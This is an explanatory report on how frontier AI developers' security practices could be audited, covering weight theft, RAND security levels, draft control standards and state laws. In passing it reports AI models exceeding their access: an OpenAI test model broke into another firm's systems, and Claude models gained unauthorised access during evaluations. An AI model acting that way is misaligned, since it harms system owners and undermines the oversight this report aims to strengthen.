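# Auditing and Verifying the Security Practices of AI Developers

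## What is being protected, and what an audit can establish

A security audit of an AI developer is an independent examination of how well the company protects its models, computers and confidential data. It produces a written conclusion that others can rely on. Hospitals, card processors and defence contractors have undergone comparable checks for years. Such audits are new for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Legislators, regulators and company boards are still deciding what auditors should examine and what should happen when they find a failure.

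### Model weights and the threats to them

A frontier developer's most valuable asset is its models' weights. These are the billions of numerical parameters that the developer adjusts during training and that hold what a model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a thief who copied the weights would gain many of the same capabilities without the specialist staff, vast computing infrastructure and billions of dollars needed to train the strongest models.

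A thief would also escape the developer's supervision. While the weights stay on its servers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Some developers publish their weights, and Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Someone running stolen weights could bypass the safeguards in the same way.

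A person who tampers with the weights, or with the data and code that produce them, could change how the model behaves for every customer without removing anything from the servers. Another danger is misuse by insiders, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers who exceed their legitimate access. Limiting how much data can leave the network makes theft harder but does very little against tampering or insider misuse.

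A documented incident from spring 2026 involved insiders. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses outside vendors whose workers converse with its models and rate their answers. In April the company received an outside tip and then confirmed that a few contractors at these vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret string that lets software call a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that the access path stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning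 about it, which is evidence of a good response but not of good detection, since the company learned of the access from an outside tip.

Bloomberg had reported in April on what was probably the same episode, but with different details. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, members of a private Discord channel got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, using a contractor's credentials and information from a data leak at another company. Readers cannot tell from the published accounts which version is right, but an auditor with access to the logs might be able to.

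Outsiders know even less about how well developers would withstand a stronger attacker. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Such a rating would mean that the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic had already conceded as much about itself in its August report. According to a cybersecurity blogger's reading of that report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate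 spies, and expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that higher standard. The newspaper's report is consistent with Anthropic's admission, but neither is an audit.

### Security and safety

AI security means protecting a model and its infrastructure from people who would steal, alter or misuse them. AI safety concerns what the model itself does, for instance whether it helps a user build a weapon or acts against its operator's instructions. Either can fail without the other, for example if a spy copies a perfectly behaved model or a well-guarded model gives lethal advice.

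Laws and audits nevertheless tend to treat safety and security together. US state laws, for example, count certain cases of unauthorised access to model weights as "critical safety incidents". Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks it follows overlap considerably in their safety and security requirements.

Safety and security overlap because most safeguards on a model's behaviour work only while the developer controls the weights, so a safety claim depends on a security claim. Safeguards can also increase the need for security. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as it closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities. Models have also begun to cause security incidents. In the summer of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company's systems (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's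 hack by OpenAI*, 2026). This was a failure of both safety and security. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during evaluations, and it responded with a single statement on both subjects, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for joint audits. It proposes that auditors cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by it, information security, and social effects such as addiction. It also argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because risk comes from software, hardware and governance acting together, and an auditor who tests one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, a test of public products would miss harm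 from a model used only inside the company.

A report that covers safety and security together can give security little space. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and covers weight security in an appendix. The appendix names ten safeguards, and the company redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Anyone told that a developer has passed an audit of "safety and security" should ask how much of the work went into each.

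### The vocabulary of checking

A security control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that someone can test to see whether it is in place and working. Anthropic's ten controls include hardware security keys, limits on outgoing data, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and two-party approval, which requires a second person to agree before anyone can access the weights.

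Suppose a developer announces that it applies this rule to every copy of its strongest model. If an executive signs a statement saying so and nobody outside the company checks it, the statement is a self-attestation. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. To verify the developer's claim, a tester might request access with only one approval and see whether the system refuses. An evaluator might look at how many people can act as second approver, how often they turn down requests, and whether they understand what they are approving.

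An audit can draw on both. An audit is a systematic examination of practices and claims against stated criteria, by a qualified party independent of the people who run them. In the example, the auditor would compare the company's rule, its access records and its actual systems, and then report whether the announcement was accurate. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the work justifies. Direct tests combined with a review of the records give much more assurance than the signed statement, which gives little. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a limited audit from a thorough one.

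Access and independence are hard to combine. Company staff can see everything but have a stake in the answer, while most outsiders are independent but can see only what the company publishes. For its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it described the section as candid and largely faithful, but also found one part more reassuring than the full record supported and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. This was a useful internal check with unusually deep access, but not an audit, because Anthropic built the reviewer and the reviewer was assessing models of its own family.

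### Design, existence and operation

"Does the company have two-party approval?" sounds like one question. An auditor has to split it into three, because each needs different evidence.

To assess a control's design, an auditor asks whether it would stop the threat if everyone followed it. Two-party approval would fail this test if one administrator could operate both accounts, or if the rule covered the main store of weights but not the backups. Auditors can assess much of a control's design from documents, system diagrams and interviews.

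An auditor establishes that a control exists by confirming that it is in place on the day of the audit. A written policy does not prove this. For a control that requires a second approval, the auditor needs to see the setting in the live system or, better, watch the system reject a request that lacks that approval.

A test of operation covers the whole period under review. The auditor obtains a list of every time anyone accessed the weights in, say, six months. The auditor then draws a sample from this population and checks whether a second person's approval was recorded before each access. If somebody opened an emergency exception to this control in March and forgot to close it, the control would still pass a test of design. It might well pass a test of existence in September too, if a routine update had since removed the exception, and only the records would show that the exception had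 been open.

Anthropic's August report documents a lapse of this sort in a safety control. The company runs classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. It first deployed them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where vendors' workers give feedback on models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A tester who tried the public product during those eleven months could have seen the classifiers working and reported that the control existed. Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) while the gap was still open. It has since acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". An auditor would have needed a complete population, covering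 every route to the models, to know to check those platforms.

The setting that turned off the blocking during the lapse also turned off the logging, so there was no record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic had kept the transcripts and ran another model over them, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. The company traced 757 of these to its own teams and all but 62 of the others to deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the company had deleted the transcripts, no auditor could have established what passed through in those months. Similarly, a developer that keeps no records of access to its model weights can prove the design and existence of its controls, but auditors must take its word for how they operated.

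### Who can do what

Six kinds of actor share the work, and none can do all of it. A legislature can make a duty binding and give an agency the power to enforce it. It can also let that power lapse. The federal rules on security at high-risk chemical plants lost their statutory authority in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how American industries enforce security standards, describes this case.

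Standards bodies write the detailed requirements, which legislators usually lack the expertise to write, but they cannot compel anyone to comply on their own. The electricity industry's standards body ran a voluntary regime for years, and some companies did not fully comply. An act of Congress in 2005 gave the body power to penalise them. A regulator can demand documents, inspect premises and impose penalties, but only as far as its staffing allows. The office that enforces federal health data rules lost 30 per cent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023, and at one point was down to 60 investigators, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

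An external auditor examines the company and reports its findings, but has no power to punish. It is valuable because it is independent. An internal audit team is only partly independent, because its members do not run the controls they examine but still work for the company. They know the systems and can check them throughout the year, but outsiders have less reason to trust their conclusions.

A board committee receives the findings of both and can order managers to spend money, repair a control or delay a release. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so when the August report appeared.

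### From advice to consequence

Mitch and colleagues doubt that leaving security to the companies is enough, though they take the argument for it seriously. Companies have commercial reasons to guard their intellectual property, they employ capable engineers, and several have voluntarily published security frameworks. But security costs money and slows development, so a developer that expects its rivals to economise has reason to economise too. Much of the harm from a stolen model would also fall on people outside the company, and a firm has little incentive to pay for protecting them. Heavy requirements also carry risks, especially for smaller firms, which may be unable to afford them, and for competition with developers abroad.

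When a government or an industry decides to act, expert advice has to go through several stages before it changes what a company does. Someone must turn the advice into a requirement precise enough to test, and a law or contract must make that requirement binding. Someone must then check whether the company complies and report the result to people who can act on it, and failure must have a consequence. If any stage is missing, the earlier ones lose most of their effect. For example, a company can more easily ignore a precise rule if nobody checks whether it complies.

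Mitch and colleagues reached a similar picture by comparing compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and defence contracting. They found four elements in all of them:

- leadership and institutional capacity, meaning the legal authority, money and expertise to run the regime;
- security requirements, which set out what companies must protect and how;
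- compliance verification, such as audits, self-certification, reporting duties and continuous monitoring;
- enforcement, through penalties, the loss of benefits such as government contracts, or public disclosure of failures.

Where one of these was weak, the regimes achieved less compliance and left more gaps. The federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use could not process applications fast enough, and some agencies used services it had not authorised. In the payment card industry, independent tests showed that some approved scanning tools did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

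The payment card case also shows a limit of the study, because those companies were insecure despite being compliant on paper, and Mitch and colleagues could mostly observe only compliance. They state that there was too little public data on the security performance of regulated companies to draw firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security. They looked mainly at American regimes, some features of which may reflect political bargains, and they interviewed few current employees of AI developers. Their finding about the four elements is therefore good evidence of how regimes fail to achieve compliance, but weaker evidence of what keeps attackers out. Their ratings of government-enforced standards as offering "high" security and industry certification as "medium-low" are reasoned judgements about designs that nobody has yet tried on AI developers.

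## Turning expert advice into requirements that can be checked

Rules on protecting model weights usually start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out who might steal them, how, and what it would take to stop each kind of thief. The five-level scale in the Financial Times report of December 2026 comes from this study. RAND wrote the study as advice for security teams and policymakers. Other organisations have since been turning that advice into requirements an auditor can check, and much of their work is still in draft.

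### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. Its study covers only the theft of model weights, not tampering or the misuse of legitimate access to a model, so a developer could score well on the scale and still be vulnerable to sabotage.

The researchers listed 38 ways to reach and copy the weights, in nine categories. Some are common hacking methods, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, cracking passwords or finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure server. Others involve people or force, such as bribing an employee, planting a job candidate or breaking in with weapons. For each attack, they looked for evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. Where they found no public evidence, they included the attack only if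 several experts testified that it had happened, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

RAND then divided attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and asked the experts to score how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores assume the target is an average technology company with basic protections. Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. Measures against an attack start at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack, and all higher levels include them. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a company needs to defend against them only if it aims for level 4 or 5.

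| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; an access log for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Storage of weights on servers only; logs of all sensitive interactions; external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; interfaces that make copying harder; two independent layers of security |
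| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system can withstand. A system at SL3, for example, can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND separately lists the measures it estimates such a system would need at minimum. An auditor can check whether a company has implemented the listed measures, but can only estimate whether it would withstand those attackers. A report that a developer is "at level 3" may mean that it has implemented the list or that it is expected to withstand the attackers, and a company could satisfy one without the other. RAND warned that its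 lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

Some entries on the lists, such as the rule that weights stay on servers, can nearly be tested as written. Others are matters of degree, such as the SL3 entry that the security team should have "general increased capacity" compared with SL2. Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a team meets it.

The experts also agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but at the highest levels some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a drastic cut, for example to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Anyone who drafts a rule for the higher levels therefore has to take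 a side on such questions.

A requirement must also name the asset it protects. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and know-how behind the models, and lists 44 ways to steal them. A technique can leak in a conversation or a conference talk, and limits on network traffic won't prevent that. The paper therefore sets five separate levels for this knowledge, and says a company might reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2.

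### From levels to controls

The two main American efforts to make this advice more precise both build on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many entries are short instructions with blanks to fill in. For example, the control on dual authorisation, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve certain privileged commands or actions, and the organisation specifies which ones. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or sector. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers select controls, modify or supplement them, and can fill in the blanks.

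Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an overlay for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings AI companies together with chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, chips with built-in protections and a staff vetting programme. The online edition of the standard (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families.

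Thiergart and colleagues chose the overlay format because high-security organisations already use the NIST catalogue and an overlay shows exactly what SL5 adds to it. Each entry reproduces NIST's text and then supplies guidance, values for the blanks in that text, or both. For dual authorisation, the guidance requires at least one of the two people to come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff whenever an operation involves weights. It also calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic key between two people. The draft doesn't fill in the blank for which actions need two people, so the company decides. The company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit its secure facilities, so anyone who wants independent assurance would have to add that requirement.

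Some of the draft's requirements exceed what current technology can do. The draft requires companies to screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm that the screening takes place, but not that it would detect an attack by a capable state. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

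NIST's own overlays are behind schedule. NIST aimed to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline, with plans to publish drafts of an overview and a first overlay by the end of June and the final series in 2027 (NIST, 2026). The first overlay covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The volume on security controls for AI developers is fourth in the series. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* then still listed the January outline as the newest overlay text.

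NIST proposes added explanation for all 11 sample controls in the outline and a value for a blank in one, but it does not change any of the requirements themselves. These additions may help engineers, but they give auditors little more to test than the original catalogue did. NIST also assumes that users start from the catalogue's moderate-impact baseline, though it has invited comments on that choice. For AI data centres, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven baseline such as the high-impact one, which seems a better fit for assets that foreign intelligence services want.

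In July 2026 NIST published a draft on AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It examines threats to the computing environment and makes basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines. It leaves buildings, staff and the supply chain to a parallel effort. The draft's comment period closed on 25 September.

Europe already has a published standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which the European standards organisation ETSI completed in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the UK government's code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. The standard reinforces an earlier ETSI specification, which UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* says divided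 13 core principles into 72 that a company can track, from design to end of life. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the new standard as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. A minimum that ordinary software firms can meet is useful, but it is unlikely to be enough against the attackers at RAND's upper levels.

### How much to leave to the company

Whoever writes a requirement has to decide how much discretion to give the company. Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements, and find that several American regimes mix them.

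A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure a company must take. The US rules for contractors who handle classified information are prescriptive, and one security manager told the researchers that they were easier to understand and follow because they were unambiguous. Prescriptive rules also make enforcement less subjective, and they suit industries whose members run similar systems, such as card payments. Other interviewees found them too rigid for the variety of real workplaces. A security expert described the typical failure as box-ticking, in which a company completes the prescribed steps, assumes it is secure and never develops a broader strategy. Under the payment card standard, however, a company that struggles to follow a rule as written may use another measure if it can show that the alternative achieves the same objective.

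An outcome-based requirement states the objective and lets the company choose how to meet it. The federal regime for chemical plants had 18 of these, including ones for deterring theft and controlling access. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals for research. A rule requiring a fence or wall would make little sense on an open campus, where access controls on the building would work better. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, also organises its guidance by outcomes.

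Somebody has to judge whether the means a company chooses are good enough. Usually the company writes a security plan and a regulator or outside assessor reviews it, which takes skilled people on both sides and involves opinions about what counts as sufficient. This is a serious problem for model weights, because the public wants them to be impossible for foreign intelligence services to steal, and no auditor can confirm that they are.

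Risk-informed requirements become stricter as the danger grows. The chemical regime applied only to sites that held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. An AI regulator could use RAND's levels in the same way and require SL3 or SL4 depending on what a model can do. This spares companies that pose little risk from strict requirements. But the company often assesses its own risk, and it may do so badly or have an incentive to understate it. Small health care providers told federal reviewers that they lacked the expertise to complete the risk assessments that health data rules required. Large companies make mistakes too. As described above, Anthropic had not considered its vendors' feedback platforms as a source of risk.

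A mixture of risk-based, outcome-based and prescriptive rules seems best for model weights. Risk can determine which models a rule covers, and a stated outcome can explain the rule's purpose. Prescriptive wording makes sense for the few controls where a single lapse could cause a total loss, and access to the weights is the clearest case.

### Drafting a requirement for two approvals

"Restrict access to weights" is sound advice, but almost any company could claim to follow it. A more precise version might require two named people to approve each grant of read access to the weights, and each grant to expire after 30 days and be logged. An auditor could start with that requirement, but would soon need to know which weights it covers and what happens in an emergency. The draft below specifies both, using illustrative numbers.

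| Element | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Scope | All copies of the weights of every model that requires SL3 protection or higher, including backups, versions saved during training and copies that suppliers hold. The rule applies to employees, contractors, software accounts and AI agents. |
| Owner | The chief information security officer, who maintains the list of approvers and answers for any failure. |
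| Evidence | Lists of permissions exported from the live systems; approval records; and a log of every grant, renewal and expiry, which the people who grant access cannot edit. The company keeps all of these for two years. |
| Test | The auditor compares the permissions in the live systems with the approval records and watches the system reject a request that has only one approval. |
| Pass rule | Every grant the auditor examines has two valid approvals from before the access began, and none lasted more than 30 days without fresh approval. A single failure is a finding. |
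| Permitted exceptions | During an outage or security incident, one approver may grant access for up to 24 hours. The system alerts the owner immediately, and a second approver reviews the grant by the end of the next working day. |

The scope includes backups and other copies because thieves look for the least protected one. "Read access" should mean the ability to see or copy the numbers themselves, which a customer who only sends questions to the model does not have.

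The servers that handle customer requests load the weights constantly, so two people cannot approve every load. They can instead approve the software account that does the loading and review that approval every 30 days. NIST's sample text on access rights similarly covers services, models and pipelines as well as human users.

The two approvers must be independent of the request. Neither should be the person asking for access or someone who reports to that person, because a subordinate may find it hard to refuse. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that two people have less opportunity to collude. A company aiming for SL5 would also have to include an approver from its most heavily vetted tier.

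The pass rule allows no failures because one unapproved grant of access to the weights could be enough for someone to copy all of them. Many audits tolerate a small error rate because some failures matter less. If 2 per cent of employees finish their security training late, for example, the company has probably not lost much. The emergency exception makes the strict rule workable. NIST cautions organisations to consider situations that need an immediate response before they impose dual authorisation, and without an official way to act quickly, engineers are likely to create an unofficial one. The 24-hour limit prevents a forgotten exception from staying open for months.

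The draft does not limit how many people can hold access at once, the question that divided RAND's experts. A regulator who agreed with the stricter experts could add a cap, and one who was unsure could require companies to report the number every month, then use those figures to decide whether a cap is needed.

A company that meets this requirement could still have its weights stolen. An employee with two valid approvals might copy them, or a hacker might exploit a software flaw and never request access. Other requirements must address those threats, for example by limiting how much data can leave the servers. The approvers might also accept every request without reading it. To discourage this, the requirement could begin by stating its purpose, which is that nobody acting alone, and nobody who has taken over one person's account, should be able to obtain the weights. An auditor could then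 report a company that followed the wording but defeated the purpose.

### Keeping requirements current

Guidance on how to meet outcome-based rules can become outdated, even when the rules themselves are flexible and do not name particular technologies. The Department of Homeland Security had issued such guidance for the chemical plant regime's 18 standards. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not reviewed or updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Some plants found that it no longer applied to them.

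AI security changes faster than chemical plants do. In 2024 many of RAND's experts recommended confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, although the technology was not yet ready for full-scale use with AI models. Two years later Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, isolating the accelerator's memory depends on a separate processor. Companies could not have fully complied with a law requiring confidential computing in 2024, and a law that specified the 2024 version in detail might soon hold back a better one.

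Legislators can write only the general duty into the statute and authorise another body to maintain the details. NIST already has this role for federal systems. A 2014 act makes it responsible for security standards and guidelines, which it can revise without returning to Congress. Private companies may use its publications voluntarily, but procurement rules and contracts can make them binding. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the SP 800-53 catalogue has already become binding in this way, and that the data centre guidance could too once NIST finishes it.

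Industry bodies can also revise requirements, as the payment card industry's council does with its own standard. In the electricity sector, companies draft the rules through an industry body, and the federal government approves and enforces them. Mitch and colleagues found that government-led regimes may adapt more slowly, while industry-led ones may demand less. The electricity rules, for instance, did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that a leading standards organisation recommended.

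A law that tells companies to follow the latest version of a private standard also weakens democratic control, because the standards body can change their legal duties without any public decision. If the law names a particular edition instead, the duties stay fixed until somebody amends the law. The electricity arrangement avoids both problems but requires an extra approval step.

For the two-approval rule, the statute would require only that developers control access to the weights, and it would let a regulator set the details. The regulator would adopt the text in the table and could later shorten the 30 days to 14 after a public consultation. Companies could be stricter than the rule but not more lenient. The statute should also schedule regular reviews and require an extra one after any theft or serious attempt. If the regulator missed a review, it would have to explain the delay publicly,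 so that outdated guidance could not go unnoticed for long.

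## Giving the requirements legal or contractual force

The two-approval rule isn't binding until someone with authority over a developer adopts it. A legislature could put it in a statute, a government department could make it a condition of a contract, or an industry body could require it of certified members. The developer could also promise to follow it. Mitch and colleagues developed these four routes into governance models for AI security and compared them.

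### Four governance models

| Model | What makes it binding | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An act of Congress, with a new institute in the Department of Commerce to enforce it | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Purchasing rules that admit only authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
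| Industry certification | The rules of a consortium that developers choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nothing beyond the company's own promises | Low | Low | High |

Only legislation would bind developers who would rather not take part. Mitch and colleagues expect it to support the strictest requirements, including protection against foreign states, because every developer of a high-risk model would have to comply. Legislation would also be the most expensive route for companies.

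A procurement condition applies only to companies that want the contract. The RAND model would extend the existing federal programme for authorising cloud services, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. A developer with plenty of private customers can give up the federal business if the government demands too much, which limits how strict the rules can be.

Under industry certification, a developer joins by choice but must then follow the consortium's rules or lose its certificate. Mitch and colleagues think companies may follow rules more faithfully if they helped write them, even if those rules are more lenient.

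Under self-regulation, each company chooses its own practices, but the government can still help with things companies find hard to do alone. It could share intelligence about attackers, test developers' defences or let developers use its personnel vetting. Access to that vetting would help with the question about private vetting that the SL5 drafters left open.

Mitch and colleagues would base the choice of model on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI could become and how far they trust market incentives. If the main danger is theft by a foreign state, a certificate or contract that a developer can give up is a weak safeguard. But the "high" rating for legislation holds only if the legislation contains security standards. The statutes that American states have passed so far are legally binding but leave the standard to the company.

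### The electricity precedent

An industry can move from voluntary to mandatory standards. American power companies spent decades under voluntary reliability standards set by their own industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. A joint US-Canadian government task force found that companies had violated NERC's standards in the lead-up to the blackout, and its first recommendation was to make such standards mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

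The industry still drafts the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can order NERC to write one on a particular subject. The first mandatory standards became enforceable in June 2007, and the commission approved cybersecurity standards in January 2008.

The cybersecurity standards were legally binding, but the first version let companies decide which of their assets were critical and applied only to equipment that those assets depended on. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that fewer than a third of the companies that answered a survey had identified even one critical asset. NERC later replaced this discretion with fixed criteria, such as the generating capacity of a power station.

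AI developers could follow the same path from voluntary to mandatory standards, but much of the detailed work on AI security is still in draft, whereas NERC already had standards that Congress could make binding. The 2003 blackout was also obvious, while a foreign intelligence service that copied a model's weights would try to leave no trace. Legislators who wait for an equivalent disaster might never learn that it had happened.

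### Whom the rules cover, and from when

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier developers. The California Legislature passed the first, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. The New York State Legislature followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and then the Illinois General Assembly with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers the most capable models on the European market, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how their providers can comply. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

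| Instrument | Whom the security duty covers | What it demands on security | Who supervises | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework that includes practices for securing unreleased weights | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
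| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same, with the practices described "in detail" | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
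| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign its safety and security chapter | Name the attackers to withstand; adopt listed measures or equivalents | AI Office | Published July 2025 |
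| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (since December listed as SpaceX) | Controls on how models behave; no commitment to protect weights | No agency | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

Published summaries of New York's law disagree because the legislature amended it before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a test for large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test. All three states now define a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. They also all define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. New York exempts accredited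 colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

A company that trains such a model but earns less has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework, so it has no duty to describe how it protects its weights, even though the company's revenue would not matter to a thief.

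The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the thresholds. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers.

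The states differ more in their choice of supervisor than in their thresholds. California and Illinois chose emergency management agencies, whose main role under the acts is to receive and review reports. New York chose its financial regulator, which has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017. Large developers will pay for a new office within the regulator, which may issue regulations to implement the act. The office can consider requiring developers to publish or report more information, but the legislature did not expressly authorise it to set a minimum level of protection for model weights.

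From 1 January 2027, a large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file in New York and Illinois before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but does not cover security.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

In the state laws, a "frontier AI framework" is a document in which a large developer sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

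This clause covers tampering as well as theft, so in that respect it is broader than RAND's 2024 study. It does not cover the techniques behind a model, and it does not clearly cover people who use a model without permission but leave the weights in place, as the vendors' workers did at Anthropic in spring 2026.

The three acts also do not define "unreleased". The most sensible reading is that weights remain unreleased until the developer publishes them, even if millions of customers already use the model over the internet. A developer that took the word to mean "not yet launched" could leave its main commercial models out of this part of the framework.

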